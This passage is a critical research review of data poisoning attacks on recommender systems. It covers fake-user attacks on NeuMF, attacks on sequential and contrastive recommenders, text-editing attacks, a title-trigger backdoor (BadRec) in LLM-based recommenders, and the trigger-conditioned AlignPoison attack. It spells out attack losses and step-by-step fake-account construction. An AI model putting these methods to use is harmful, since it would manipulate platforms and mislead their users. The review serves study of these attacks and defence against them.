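Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker can calculate exactly how fake data affects a model through training, by storing the model at every training step and working backwards through all the steps. The memory and time required grow with the number of steps. On an artificial dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, the exact method achieved a hit ratio of 0.568. Working back through only the last 5% of the steps achieved 0.368, about 65% as much, with a small part of the memory and time.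 They warn that this proportion could differ on other data.

### Starting from the result

Huang and colleagues avoid the calculation by first training a model that behaves as if the attack had already succeeded. They then use that model to predict what a fake user would like.

They first need a smooth replacement for the hit ratio. For each genuine user u, they compare the target item t with the lowest-scoring item on u's recommendation list:

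l_u = max{ min log ŷ(u,i) − log ŷ(u,t), −κ }

where the minimum runs over the items i on the list. Suppose the last item on the list scores 0.30 and the target scores 0.03. The loss is then log 10, or about 2.3. If the target rises to 0.15 the loss falls to 0.69, and it reaches zero when the two are level. Fang and colleagues' loss compared the target with every item on the list and so rewarded a high position. This one is mainly concerned with getting the target onto the list.

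The constant κ is a safety margin. With κ = 0, the loss would stop falling as soon as the target made the list, and a slightly different training run might push it off again. Huang and colleagues set κ to 1, so the loss can keep falling until the target's score is about 2.7 times that of the lowest-scoring item on the list.

The attacker's full loss adds up l_u over all the genuine users who have not rated the target, and includes a penalty on large ratings, as in the graph attack:

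G(y_v) = ‖y_v‖² + η · Σ l_u

The model that imitates a successful attack is called the poison model. It has the same structure and settings as the target recommender, and its training has two stages. In pre-training, it learns from the existing data with the ordinary loss L, like any other recommender. In poison training, it continues with a combined loss:

L + λ · G(ŷ_v)

Here ŷ_v, the model's own prediction of the fake user's ratings, replaces the ratings themselves, so there is no need to calculate how training would respond to each rating. With the paper's default values, λ = 0.01 and η = 100, the combined loss is L + 0.01 · ‖ŷ_v‖² + Σ l_u.

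The Σ l_u term pushes the target up genuine users' rankings, while L keeps the model's other predictions sensible. Without L, poison training could produce a model that recommends the target to everyone and predicts nothing else correctly. Such a model would be useless for planning the attack, because a real platform checks its recommender's accuracy and would never end up with one like it.

### Choosing the fillers

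The attack builds its fake users in sequence:

1. Add a new fake user to the data, with the top rating for the target item.
2. Start a new poison model and put it through pre-training and poison training.
3. Use the model to predict how much the fake user would like every item.
4. Multiply each prediction by the item's selection probability, and take the n items with the highest results as fillers.
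5. Lower the selection probability of those fillers, add the finished account to the data, and return to the first step.

The attacker trains one poison model per fake user instead of retraining after every small change to a rating. On the larger MovieLens dataset, Huang and colleagues saved more time by producing five fake users from each model.

The selection probability prevents the accounts from all using the same fillers. Despite its name, it is a deterministic weight that starts at 1 for every item and is multiplied by δ each time the attack uses that item. With δ = 0.9, a film that has a predicted score of 0.9 and has served as a filler three times drops to 0.66, behind an unused film with a score of 0.7. Huang and colleagues used δ = 0.9 on MovieLens 100K and 0.3 on the music data, where a single use lowers an item from 0.9 to 0.27. With 47 fake users on MovieLens, the most common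 filler appeared in 13 accounts, while no filler appeared more than twice on the music data.

Spreading the fillers ties the target to more parts of the catalogue. It also guards against relying too much on one model's predictions, which vary between training runs. On MovieLens 100K, the attack worked better with δ below 1 than with no spreading, and best at about 0.9.

The attack draws the fake users' ratings for their filler items from a normal distribution fitted to each item's genuine ratings, as in the graph attack. These values do not affect NeuMF, which uses only the fact that a rating exists, but are meant to make the accounts look normal to anyone checking for fakes.

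The method's weak point is the step from the poison model to the fake user. A user who fits the poison model does not necessarily have ratings that would help produce it. Huang and colleagues argue that a user is most likely to have rated the items with high predicted scores, so an account with those ratings should make a real recommender more like the poison model. This is plausible, but they offer no proof, and the evidence for the method is its performance in experiments.

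### Results against NeuMF

Huang and colleagues used the MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and Last.fm datasets. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users and 3,706 films. Last.fm records which tags people gave to artists. After Huang and colleagues removed users and artists with fewer than ten interactions, 701 users and 1,594 artists remained.

Each fake user rated the target and 30 fillers, and each recommendation list held ten items. The results are averages over ten target items of each kind, or five on MovieLens-1M. Because NeuMF's results vary noticeably between training runs, each measurement used 30 runs. In these main tests the attacker knew the network's structure, its settings and all the training data, but the paper also covers attackers who know less and platforms that screen for fake users.

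The table gives hit ratios with 5% fake users. Unpopular targets had fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens 100K, fewer than 10 on MovieLens-1M and fewer than 12 on Last.fm.

| Data and target | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Matrix factorisation | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
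| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |

The poison model did best in every row, but its lead varied widely. The lead was largest for unpopular films on MovieLens 100K, where 47 fake accounts put a film that would otherwise have been on nobody's list onto the lists of about 19 of the 943 users. The best older attack reached about three. With nine fake accounts, or 1% of users, the poison model got the film to about two people.

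Huang and colleagues highlight that, on Last.fm, their attack helped unpopular artists reach about 52.6 times more users than before, which is roughly 54 times as many, or about 11 users. But the random attack, which uses no information about the model, reached 39 times as many, or about 8 users. The multiple is misleading for the same reasons as the graph attack's factor of 580.

For random targets on Last.fm, the poison model's lead over the random attack is small enough to be uncertain. The gap is 0.0027, while the hit ratios of the ten artists have a standard deviation of about 0.01 under either attack. The poison model could still have done slightly better on most of the artists, but the averages are not enough to tell. The gap for unpopular films on MovieLens 100K is much more convincing, because it is 0.0173, larger than the standard deviation of either attack.

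In every row of the table, the accounts the attacker registered outnumbered the people who saw the target. On MovieLens-1M, 302 accounts put an unpopular film in front of about 36 users. Fang and colleagues' attack on Amazon videos had reached almost six people per account, though on a different system and much sparser data.

An attack size of 5% is also large. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that even 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, so 5% would be 50,000. Their attack uses at most 0.1%. It first promotes a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend to the intended audience, and has the fake users choose the trigger and the target item together. Against a matrix factorisation system on Amazon book data, this gave a top-20 hit ratio of 1.1%, while the closest earlier attack achieved nothing. They did not test NeuMF, but the result suggests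 that a well-planned attack may not need 5%.

### Popularity, sparsity and the number of fillers

Huang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items gain more because they have fewer competitors. When a target rises, similar items tend to rise with it and compete for the same places. To support this, they say that the hit ratios of all items add up to 1. The sum is actually K (10 for top-10 lists), because every user's list has K places and each place adds one hit. The number of places is still fixed, so their point about competition holds.

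But their claim that unpopular items gain more holds mainly when gains are measured as multiples of where the items started. On MovieLens 100K, unpopular films gained more users than random ones. On MovieLens-1M and Last.fm, unpopular items gained fewer users than random ones, and their multiples were larger because they started with so few.

Tang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that unpopular items are harder to promote. They designed fake users on a matrix factorisation model and used them against six recommenders, including NeuMF, on Gowalla data with 1% fake users. They measured the share of users with at least one of five target places in their top 50. For NeuMF, this rose from 11.8% to 12.5% when the targets were among the most popular 5% of places, and from 0.2% to 1.8% when they came from the less popular half. The unpopular places gained about twice as many users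 but still reached far fewer in total. On the other five recommenders, the popular places gained more. The two papers disagree partly because one emphasises growth and the other the final level, but the recommender also seems to matter.

Sparsity poorly explains the results of Huang and colleagues. They attribute the attacks' greater success on Last.fm to its sparsity, as Fang and colleagues did for Amazon. The filtered Last.fm data has 3.3% of its cells filled, compared with 6.3% for MovieLens 100K. But MovieLens-1M is also sparser than MovieLens 100K, at 4.5%, and the poison model raised the exposure of random targets by about the same factor on both MovieLens datasets. For unpopular targets, it reached a larger share of users on MovieLens 100K than on Last.fm.

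The number of fillers had no consistent effect either. On MovieLens 100K the attack worked best with 20 fillers and got worse with more, while on Last.fm its success first fell and then rose as fillers were added. Huang and colleagues think a fake user with few fillers has little influence, while a long list will include items that don't help the target or even compete with it. An attacker would have to find the best number for each dataset.

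### How strong was the matrix factorisation attack?

The matrix factorisation attack is the only one of the three older attacks that optimises anything, so it should be the hardest to beat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* for an attacker who knows everything about the recommender. The attack repeatedly trains the factorisation on genuine and fake data, estimates how each fake rating affects the attacker's goal, and adjusts the ratings to advance that goal. This method, projected gradient ascent (PGA), is the counterpart of the projected gradient descent in Fang and colleagues' attack.

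PGA handles the bilevel problem by using the conditions that a trained factorisation must satisfy. Each item's embedding must balance the errors in predicting all its ratings, including the fake ones. Li, Wang and colleagues differentiate this condition to estimate how the embedding would shift if a fake rating changed.

PGA is a weak baseline on NeuMF for two reasons. First, it randomly chooses which items each fake user will rate and optimises only the values of the ratings. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) also describes PGA's filler items as random. Second, Huang and colleagues convert every rating to 1 before training NeuMF. If they followed the original PGA method, this conversion discarded most of what PGA had optimised and kept the random choice of items.

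Second, PGA promotes an item by trying to raise its total predicted rating across all users. That total can rise a lot without the item entering any user's top ten.

The results fit this explanation. PGA did about as well as the random attack on Last.fm, slightly worse for random targets on MovieLens-1M, and only a little better on MovieLens-100K. Huang and colleagues attribute its weakness to NeuMF's nonlinear branch, for which PGA was not designed. The branch may contribute, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of losing the rating values.

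PGA also did poorly against matrix factorisation, the kind of model it was designed to attack. One test in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* targeted a matrix factorisation model trained on implicit data from MovieLens-1M, with 1% fake users. The share of users with at least one of five target items in their top 20 was 6.1% without an attack, 6.2% under the random attack and 6.7% under PGA. It reached 7.4% under RevAdv, which more accurately calculates an attack's effect through training. The poison model's lead over PGA is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a matrix factorisation attack that used well-chosen fillers.

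### When fake users need not rate the target

In all the attacks so far, every fake user rates the target. Huang and colleagues also tested the attacks without that rule, using random targets on MovieLens 100K. Each attack chose 31 items by its usual method and included the target only if the method picked it.

The older attacks stopped working. With 5% fake users, their hit ratios were 0.0024 or 0.0025, which matches the result with no attack, to within rounding. This is unsurprising because a fake account that picks 31 of 1,682 films at random has less than a 2% chance of including the target, so on average only about one of the 47 fake accounts would have rated it.

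The poison model still raised the hit ratio from 0.0025 to 0.0064, or from about two users to six. That is less than half of what it achieved when every account rated the target, but it shows that the model's choices carry useful information. The increase may not come from fillers alone, because some fake accounts may still have rated the target. Poison training raises the target's predicted scores for genuine users and may do the same for fake ones, in which case the model would often pick the target itself. Huang and colleagues do not report how many fake accounts rated it.

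### The attack on other recommenders

Huang and colleagues say their method can work against any deep-learning recommender, because the attacker can build the poison model to match the target. They tested it only on NeuMF and versions of it with different numbers of layers.

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes the attack as a baseline, under the name DLAttack, and reports mixed results. Against generalised matrix factorisation, which is NeuMF's linear branch used alone, DLAttack put targets in the top 50 for 0.21% of users on DouBan and 0.39% on Epinions, compared with 0.17% and 0.32% for the random attack. Against LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, it reached 0.22%, compared with 0.20% for the random attack and 0.23% for the bandwagon attack.

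The poison model did much better against SSL4Rec, a contrastive system that also uses item information. It reached 3.25% of users on Epinions, compared with 0.82% for the random attack, and 1.38% on DouBan, compared with 0.19%. Against the same system on MovieLens-1M, however, it did worse than the random attack. The poison model's advantage therefore depends on both the recommender and the data.

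Later attacks tend to solve the bilevel problem more directly, usually with matrix factorisation as the surrogate model because it is simple and quick to train. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* includes neither NeuMF nor the poison-model attack in its benchmark.

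## Poisoning sequential and generative recommenders

Unlike NeuMF and LightGCN, which ignore the order of a user's actions, a sequential recommender uses a person's actions, from oldest to newest, to predict the next one. For example, a shopper who has just bought a camera might see memory cards first. To poison such a system, an attacker has to decide the order in which a fake user chooses items as well as which items to choose.

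### Predicting the next item

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, define the task as finding the item i that maximises

P(next item = i | i₁, i₂, …, i_m)

where i₁ to i_m are the user's past items in order. SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender, computes an embedding for the user from the embeddings of those items, giving more weight to the ones that matter most for the prediction. It then scores each candidate by the dot product of the two embeddings. Because the history is an input, a single new action can change the recommendations without any retraining.

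During training, the model learns to predict each item in a user's history from the items before it. If a fake user chooses A, then B, then the target T, the model learns to predict B after A, and T after A and B. If the fake user chooses T first, the model learns to predict what follows T, but this history doesn't train it to recommend T.

Zhao and colleagues' attack, DDSP, uses a surrogate model to build fake histories one item at a time. On its own, the surrogate tends to insert the target repeatedly, which looks suspicious and links the target to few other items. DDSP therefore picks each item based on both its predicted score and how much it differs from the items already in the history.

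DDSP is also meant to do less damage to the recommender's accuracy. Earlier attack losses reward the target for overtaking the items on a user's list, which pushes down things the user really likes. DDSP instead minimises

Σ (ŷ(u,i) − ŷ(u,t))²

over the items i on each user's list, so the target only has to draw level. Zhao and colleagues say this removes the conflict between promoting the target and recommending well. It seems to reduce the conflict at most, because while the target trails an item, the loss falls if the target rises or if the item drops.

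DDSP raised the target item's top-10 hit ratio in SASRec from 0.0001 to 0.0429 on Amazon beauty products, using 1% fake users and access to 10% of the genuine histories. The item therefore reached the top 10 for about 960 of 22,363 users, or about four for every fake account. The random attack had no visible effect, and the bandwagon attack reached only 0.0003. Each dataset had just one target item, so the figure could depend heavily on which item that was.

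The evidence on accuracy is weaker. SASRec ranked the user's next item in its top ten 7.70% of the time before the attack and 7.32% afterwards. The random attack lowered this to 7.30%, even though it has no loss function that could create a conflict.

### Contrastive learning, with and without order

CLeaR, the attack that spreads embeddings more evenly, needs fake users but no edited text. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* tested it on recommenders that ignore the order of interactions, with 1% fake users and an attacker who knew the model. On data from the review site Epinions, CLeaR got its target items into the top-50 lists of 0.95% of users in plain LightGCN and 3.4% to 5.6% of users in four contrastive systems.

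In SSL4Rec, the most vulnerable system, CLeaR reached 5.6% of users with both of its parts, 3.6% with only the part that directly promotes the target, and 1.6% with only the part that spreads the embeddings. Spreading the embeddings therefore helps, but direct promotion has a larger effect.

The pattern did not hold for sequential recommenders in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They attacked SASRec and CL4SRec, which adds contrastive learning by comparing altered versions of each user's history. On the beauty data, CLeaR reached a top-10 hit ratio of 0.0351 against SASRec but only 0.0034 against CL4SRec. DDSP also did worse against CL4SRec, at 0.0317, though part of its drop may be because its surrogate had the same design as SASRec. These results give no reason to think that contrastive learning makes a sequential recommender easier to poison.

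### Recommenders that read item text

Some newer systems represent an item by its title and description instead of an ID number. This lets them recommend a product that nobody has bought yet, but it also gives sellers, who write the text, a new way to cheat. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes text attacks as far cheaper than registering large numbers of fake users.

*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces TextSimu, an attack that needs no fake users. It finds popular items similar to the target and extracts their most characteristic keywords. Several copies of a language model, each with a different persona, then rewrite the target's text to resemble the text of those items, and revise it based on how often the recommender shows the target.

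Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four recommenders that read text, with unpopular items as targets. On their beauty data, TextSimu's top-50 hit ratio ranged from 2.8% in MoRec to 7.4% in Recformer, the system that relies most on text. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never exceeded 0.12% on that data. Combining TextSimu's edited text with random fake users raised Recformer's hit ratio to 9.9%.

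These datasets probably favour text attacks. The beauty data has about 1.5 interactions per user, so the models had little behaviour to learn from and had to depend on descriptions. Catalogue size also seems to matter, since TextSimu reached only 0.9% to 1.3% on office products, which has more than 200,000 items.

In other systems, a large language model makes the recommendation by predicting the next item from a prompt containing the user's history. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked such a system with edited titles and 2% fake users. They planned the attack, PUDA, on a copy trained partly on the system's own answers. On a larger set of beauty products, PUDA raised the top-10 hit ratio of very unpopular items from 0.0105% to 0.0405%.

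The data has 40,226 users, so that is a rise from about four people to 16, for an attacker with roughly 800 fake accounts. On book data from Goodreads, PUDA got no target into anyone's top ten. Its top-50 hit ratio there was 0.0657%, the same as that of an older attack that uses no fake users and only inserts punctuation into titles.

The gap between PUDA and TextSimu may be partly due to how much text each attacker could change. PUDA accepts a new title only if its meaning stays very close to the original, while TextSimu's language models can rewrite the whole description. The two papers also use different recommenders and data, so comparing them does not show how much the amount of editable text matters.

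Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, report far higher success with BadRec, another attack that uses edited titles and fake users. It adds a short piece of text, such as "5v", to the titles of several items, and fake users with random or copied histories then choose those items. The model learns to recommend any item whose title contains the added text, regardless of the user's tastes. Ning and colleagues imagine a dishonest employee planting the backdoor and selling the text to retailers.

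With 1% of the training examples poisoned, BadRec succeeded in 96% to 100% of tests on a system called LLaRA. In each test, the researchers took an item from the candidates listed in the prompt, added the attack's text to its title and checked whether the model chose it. The target was therefore already on a shortlist, unlike PUDA's targets. Without an attack, LLaRA picked the correct item 41% to 48% of the time, which suggests that the lists were short. BadRec's near-perfect rate therefore does not mean that nearly every customer of a large shop would see the item.

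### Generating an item's identifier

A generative recommender can also work without putting item titles in the prompt. TIGER converts each item's content embedding into a short sequence of codes, called a semantic ID, and recommends an item by generating its codes in order (*From Interests to Semantic IDs*, 2026). *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) cites OneRec, a large-scale system, as a sign that the approach is moving into production.

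Residual quantisation is the usual way to make the codes. The first code identifies the closest match to the item's embedding in a learned table of reference points. The second identifies the closest match to the difference between the embedding and that first point, and so on. Similar items therefore tend to share their first code, and some share all their codes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* that counting matching IDs instead of matching items can roughly double the apparent hit ratio.

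Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, give an example from Amazon's industrial products. A digital caliper has the codes 104, 186 and 66, while a digital angle gauge has 104, 196 and 253. The recommender reads a customer's history as a string of such codes and generates the next item's codes one by one. The probability of an item with three codes is

P(c₁ | history) · P(c₂ | history, c₁) · P(c₃ | history, c₁, c₂)

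Suppose those three probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 for some item, so its overall probability is 0.004. To avoid scoring the whole catalogue, the system uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sequences at each step. If the item's first code is not among those kept, the system never considers the other two, even if they would have scored well.

An attacker who can add histories but cannot change the codes has to make the model more likely to generate the target's whole code sequence, starting with the first code. The model's output depends on its input history, so the attacker can try to change the output for one particular kind of history.

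### Promotion after a trigger

Most of the attacks described so far aim at global promotion, which means putting the target on as many recommendation lists as possible. Researchers measure success across all users or a large group of them. In conditional poisoning, the attacker wants the system to recommend the target only after a user interacts with a chosen trigger item. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants a product to appear after people interact with a popular item.

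Formally, the attacker picks a trigger I and a target T, and tries to increase

P(T is in the top K | history P, then I)

for genuine histories P. A high success rate here can mean little overall exposure. If one history in a hundred ends with the trigger, a rise of 36 percentage points among those histories adds only 0.36 points to the hit ratio across all of them. For a seller, though, those may be the most valuable customers to reach, and a small overall change is harder for the platform to notice.

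Earlier attacks used triggers differently. *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (2023) planted backdoors in pre-trained sequential recommenders to promote items to everyone or to a chosen group of users. Li and colleagues' trigger was a fake user, and BadRec's was text in the target's title. Mao and colleagues did use a trigger item, but they used it to link the target to a group's existing tastes. They counted every group member who saw the target, whether or not that person had ever chosen the trigger.

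### How AlignPoison chooses its histories

In Zhang and colleagues' AlignPoison, the attacker adds a small share of fake user histories to the training data. The attacker can see the full catalogue, send the recommender any history and read the top-K list it returns. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the codes, real users' histories or overall popularity figures, and cannot edit item descriptions or prompts.

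Every fake history consists of a short prefix Q, then the trigger I, then the target T. Zhang and colleagues pair popular triggers with targets from the least popular 20% of items. The attack's main task is to choose good prefixes, which it does using two signals from the recommender's answers.

One signal is how strongly the model supports the trigger after a given prefix. To measure this, the attacker submits the prefix as a history and notes the trigger's rank in the returned list. AlignPoison discards the prefix if the trigger is not on the list.

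The other is how often the recommender shows the items in the prefix. The attacker submits catalogue items one at a time and counts how often each item appears in the recommendations. For a prefix of two items, AlignPoison takes the geometric mean of their shares of all appearances. If one item has a 2% share and the other 0.5%, the prefix gets 1%.

It then combines the signals into a score:

U(Q) = φ(rank of I after Q)^a · (share of Q)^b

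where φ is larger for better ranks, and a and b set the weight of each signal. The reason for multiplying is that the share of real histories ending in Q and then I equals how often Q occurs times how often I follows it. The score thus estimates how common a context is. It does not directly measure how easily the model will learn to recommend the target in that context, which Zhang and colleagues leave to their experiments.

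Finally, AlignPoison samples prefixes with probabilities proportional to exp(U(Q)/α). A small α concentrates the fake histories on the best-scoring prefixes, and a large one spreads them out. The attack worked best at a middle value of 0.5.

### What AlignPoison achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on two Amazon product datasets, Industrial and Office, and the MicroLens short-video dataset. The recommender generated codes with a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the same test histories, all ending in the trigger, to a clean model and a poisoned model, then subtracted the clean model's hit ratio from the poisoned model's.

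The table shows that difference in percentage points for top-10 lists. All the fake histories end with the trigger and the target, so the rows differ only in the prefix.

| Prefix | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | MicroLens, 0.5% | MicroLens, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Popular items | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
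| Items that occur with the target | 16.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Adapted from DDSP | 20.5 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison did best in every column, and its advantage was clearest with few fake histories. With 0.5% fake histories on Industrial, it raised target hits by 36.7 points, compared with 22.7 for the best alternative. In one Industrial test, the attack moved a metal clamp from outside the clean model's top 50 to first place for a customer whose latest item was the digital caliper.

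On the Office dataset with 1% fake histories, AlignPoison scored only slightly higher than random prefixes, 33.9 points to 33.5. It scored lower on shorter lists, 29.6 to 31.5 for the top five and 25.7 to 25.8 for the top three. An attacker with that many fake histories could have chosen prefixes at random and done about as well without the queries.

Most of the effect on the Amazon data comes from placing the trigger directly before the target. With 1% fake histories on Industrial, a random prefix followed by the target raised hits by only 0.1 points, while inserting the trigger between them raised hits by 43.3 points. Every test history ends with the trigger, which favours the triggered attack, so this is not a fair comparison of conditional and global promotion. It does show that the model readily learns a link between two items from a small amount of fake data.

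The trigger's rank also contributes more than popularity. On Office, for top-three lists, choosing prefixes by both signals raised hits by 16.6 points, the same as in the main test with 0.5% fake histories. Choosing by the trigger's rank alone raised them by 11.2 points, and choosing by popularity alone by 4.8. Random prefixes raised hits by 10.0 points in the main test. Choosing by popularity alone therefore seems worse than choosing at random, and popularity seems to help only among prefixes that already lead to the trigger.

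Some of the results look quite noisy. Doubling the number of fake histories cut the gain from popular prefixes on Office by more than half and did not help AlignPoison on MicroLens. The paper reports one random seed and no error bars. On Industrial, all the figures for popular and co-occurring prefixes are multiples of 1/75 after rounding, which suggests that the test used only about 75 histories, so each would change the result by 1.3 percentage points. The large gaps on MicroLens and on Industrial at 0.5% look more trustworthy than the small one on Office.

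Other tests on MicroLens support the finding. With 0.5% fake histories, AlignPoison also beat the alternatives on a different language model, with 18.7 points against 13.6 for the closest. One-item prefixes gave 17.5 points, two-item prefixes 23.2 and three-item prefixes 23.6, so making the fake histories even longer would gain the attacker little. Limiting the prefix search to 100 queries worked nearly as well as searching all candidates.

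Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack works by steering the model in context rather than by flooding the data, because each trigger appears far more often in genuine histories than in fake ones. This is a good argument about the triggers, but it doesn't extend to the targets. On MicroLens, each target originally appeared one to five times in training. If the 0.5% refers to the 37,842 training interactions, the attacker added about 190 histories, or nine or ten for each of 20 targets, so most of what the model learned about a target could have come from the attacker.

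It is also unclear how much the promotion depends on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rise after the trigger does not show that the target stays hidden elsewhere. They built a set of test histories without the trigger to measure this, but report no results from it. They do report ordinary accuracy on histories that do not end in a trigger. With 0.5% fake histories, the top-10 hit ratio for users' real next items rose slightly on both Amazon datasets. On MicroLens it fell by about a third, from 0.06 to 0.04, which they call a minor drop.

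## What the attacker has to know

Black-box attackers can differ greatly in what they know. In Zhang and colleagues' AlignPoison, the attacker can query the recommender but has no real users' histories. In Fang and colleagues' hardest test, the attacker has every rating but never looks at a recommendation list.

Four kinds of knowledge about the recommender matter to an attacker. The interaction data are the contents of the user-item matrix. The algorithm is the type of model, such as a random walk or matrix factorisation. Its parameters include the numbers it learns in training and settings such as the restart probability or the number of layers. The outputs are the lists the recommender shows to users.

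An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim model, the one the platform runs, and plans fake users that work against the surrogate. The attack transfers if the same fake users also work against the victim.

| Test | Interaction data | Algorithm | Settings | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, partial data | 30% | known | known | not used |
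| Fang and colleagues, hidden restart probability | all | known | unknown | not used |
| Huang and colleagues, different number of layers | all | known | partly known | not used |
| Fang and colleagues, matrix factorisation victim | all | unknown | unknown | not used |
| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | all | unknown | unknown | not used |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlignPoison | catalogue only | unknown | unknown | used |

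The best baseline for all these tests is the random attack, which needs almost no knowledge. A planned attack may raise the hit ratio a great deal, but a random attack might have raised it just as much.

### The interaction data

Most attacks assume that the attacker can collect the user-item matrix from public pages. Tang and colleagues cite Amazon reviews, Twitter follows and Quora upvotes as examples. But they note that real systems rely much more on implicit data, such as purchases, and platforms rarely publish what people buy, click or watch.

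Huang and colleagues tested how much weaker their attack on NeuMF becomes when the attacker sees only part of the data. In one test the attacker had 30% of all ratings, and in another the attacker had all the ratings of 30% of users. The table shows hit ratios for random films on MovieLens-1M with 5% fake users. Without an attack, the hit ratio was 0.0017.

| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
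|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Poison model | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |

Without 70% of the ratings, the poison model reached about 56 users instead of 60. The random attack reached as many as before, because it picks filler items at random and NeuMF doesn't use the values of ratings. The poison model's lead over the random attack shrank from about 18 users to 14, so most of the benefit of planning remained. However, the averages cover only five films, and a difference of four users could be chance.

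The bandwagon attack's drop is odd, because 300,000 ratings should be enough to identify famous films. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues, like Fang and colleagues, measure popularity in rating data by average score, which is less reliable when the attacker sees fewer ratings.

If the 30% was a random sample, the test was also easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. Someone who scrapes a website may mostly get data from people who write many public reviews, and their tastes may differ from those of other users.

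### The settings

Fang and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows that the recommender uses a random walk but not its restart probability. The attacker assumed 0.3, while the real system used values from 0.1 to 0.9. The attack worked best when the guess was right and was somewhat less effective when it was wrong, but Fang and colleagues say it still did much better than the older attacks. They measured those older attacks only at a restart probability of 0.3, so the size of the lead at other values is uncertain.

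The three-item catalogue used earlier to explain the random walk suggests why a wrong guess about the restart probability does limited damage. When two fake users rate A and T, T's score for user 1 is exactly twice B's at any restart probability. When they rate B and T instead, T's score is always less than two-thirds of B's. An attacker could therefore guess badly and still choose the right filler, A. In a real catalogue the choice is less clear-cut, because a low restart probability gives long routes through the graph more weight and can change which fillers are best.

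Huang and colleagues hid a different setting from the attacker, the number of layers in NeuMF's multilayer branch. They designed fake users for one network and added them to the training data of another with a different number of layers. With 5% fake users on MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio for random target films was 0.0150, compared with 0.0151 on the original network. For unpopular films it fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141, which means the target film was recommended to about 13 users instead of 19. That was still four times the hit ratio of the best older attack. For unpopular artists on Last.fm, the hit ratio rose slightly.

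The attack did not outperform the three older attacks in every setting. With 1% fake users and random artists on Last.fm, it reached 0.0022, while the older attacks reached between 0.0024 and 0.0028.

The attacker in this test lacks little information, since it still has all the training data and knows that the victim is NeuMF. Changing the number of layers affects only one of the network's two branches and leaves the linear branch and the training loss unchanged. The test therefore shows only that the attack does not depend on one detail of a known design, which is weaker than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it threatens unknown recommenders. When other researchers tried the poison model on different kinds of recommender, the results were much more mixed.

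### The algorithm

Fang and colleagues' black-box test is much harder. They planned the fake users on a random-walk recommender and then used them against matrix factorisation. These are the hit ratios for random targets:

| Data and attack size | No attack | Random | Average | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1% | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| MovieLens, 5% | 0.0104 | 0.0198 | 0.0196 | 0.0226 |
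| Amazon, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.4142 | 0.4149 | 0.4158 |
| Amazon, 5% | 0.0001 | 0.5884 | 0.5895 | 0.5852 |

On the Amazon data, 51 fake users got the target item recommended to about 2,100 of the 5,073 genuine users. The optimised attack reached only about eight more people than the random attack, and with 5% fake users it reached about 16 fewer. Fang and colleagues' attack does transfer to matrix factorisation, as they say, but random fillers transfer just as well.

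The attack also did far more damage here than to the system it was planned for, where the hit ratio with 1% fake users was 0.0625. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the sparse data, on which matrix factorisation works poorly and recommends the target widely once the fake users have given it many ratings. With 51 top ratings, the target stands out whatever else the fake users rate. The effect also has something like a threshold, since every attack reached only about 3% of users when there were half as many fake users.

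On MovieLens, the optimised attack still did slightly better than the random attack at the larger attack sizes. With 5% fake users, it reached about 21 people, compared with 19 for the random attack, a lead of 14%. Against the random-walk recommender, it had reached more than three times as many people as the random attack. Nearly all the advantage of optimising the attack on this dataset therefore came from knowing the algorithm.

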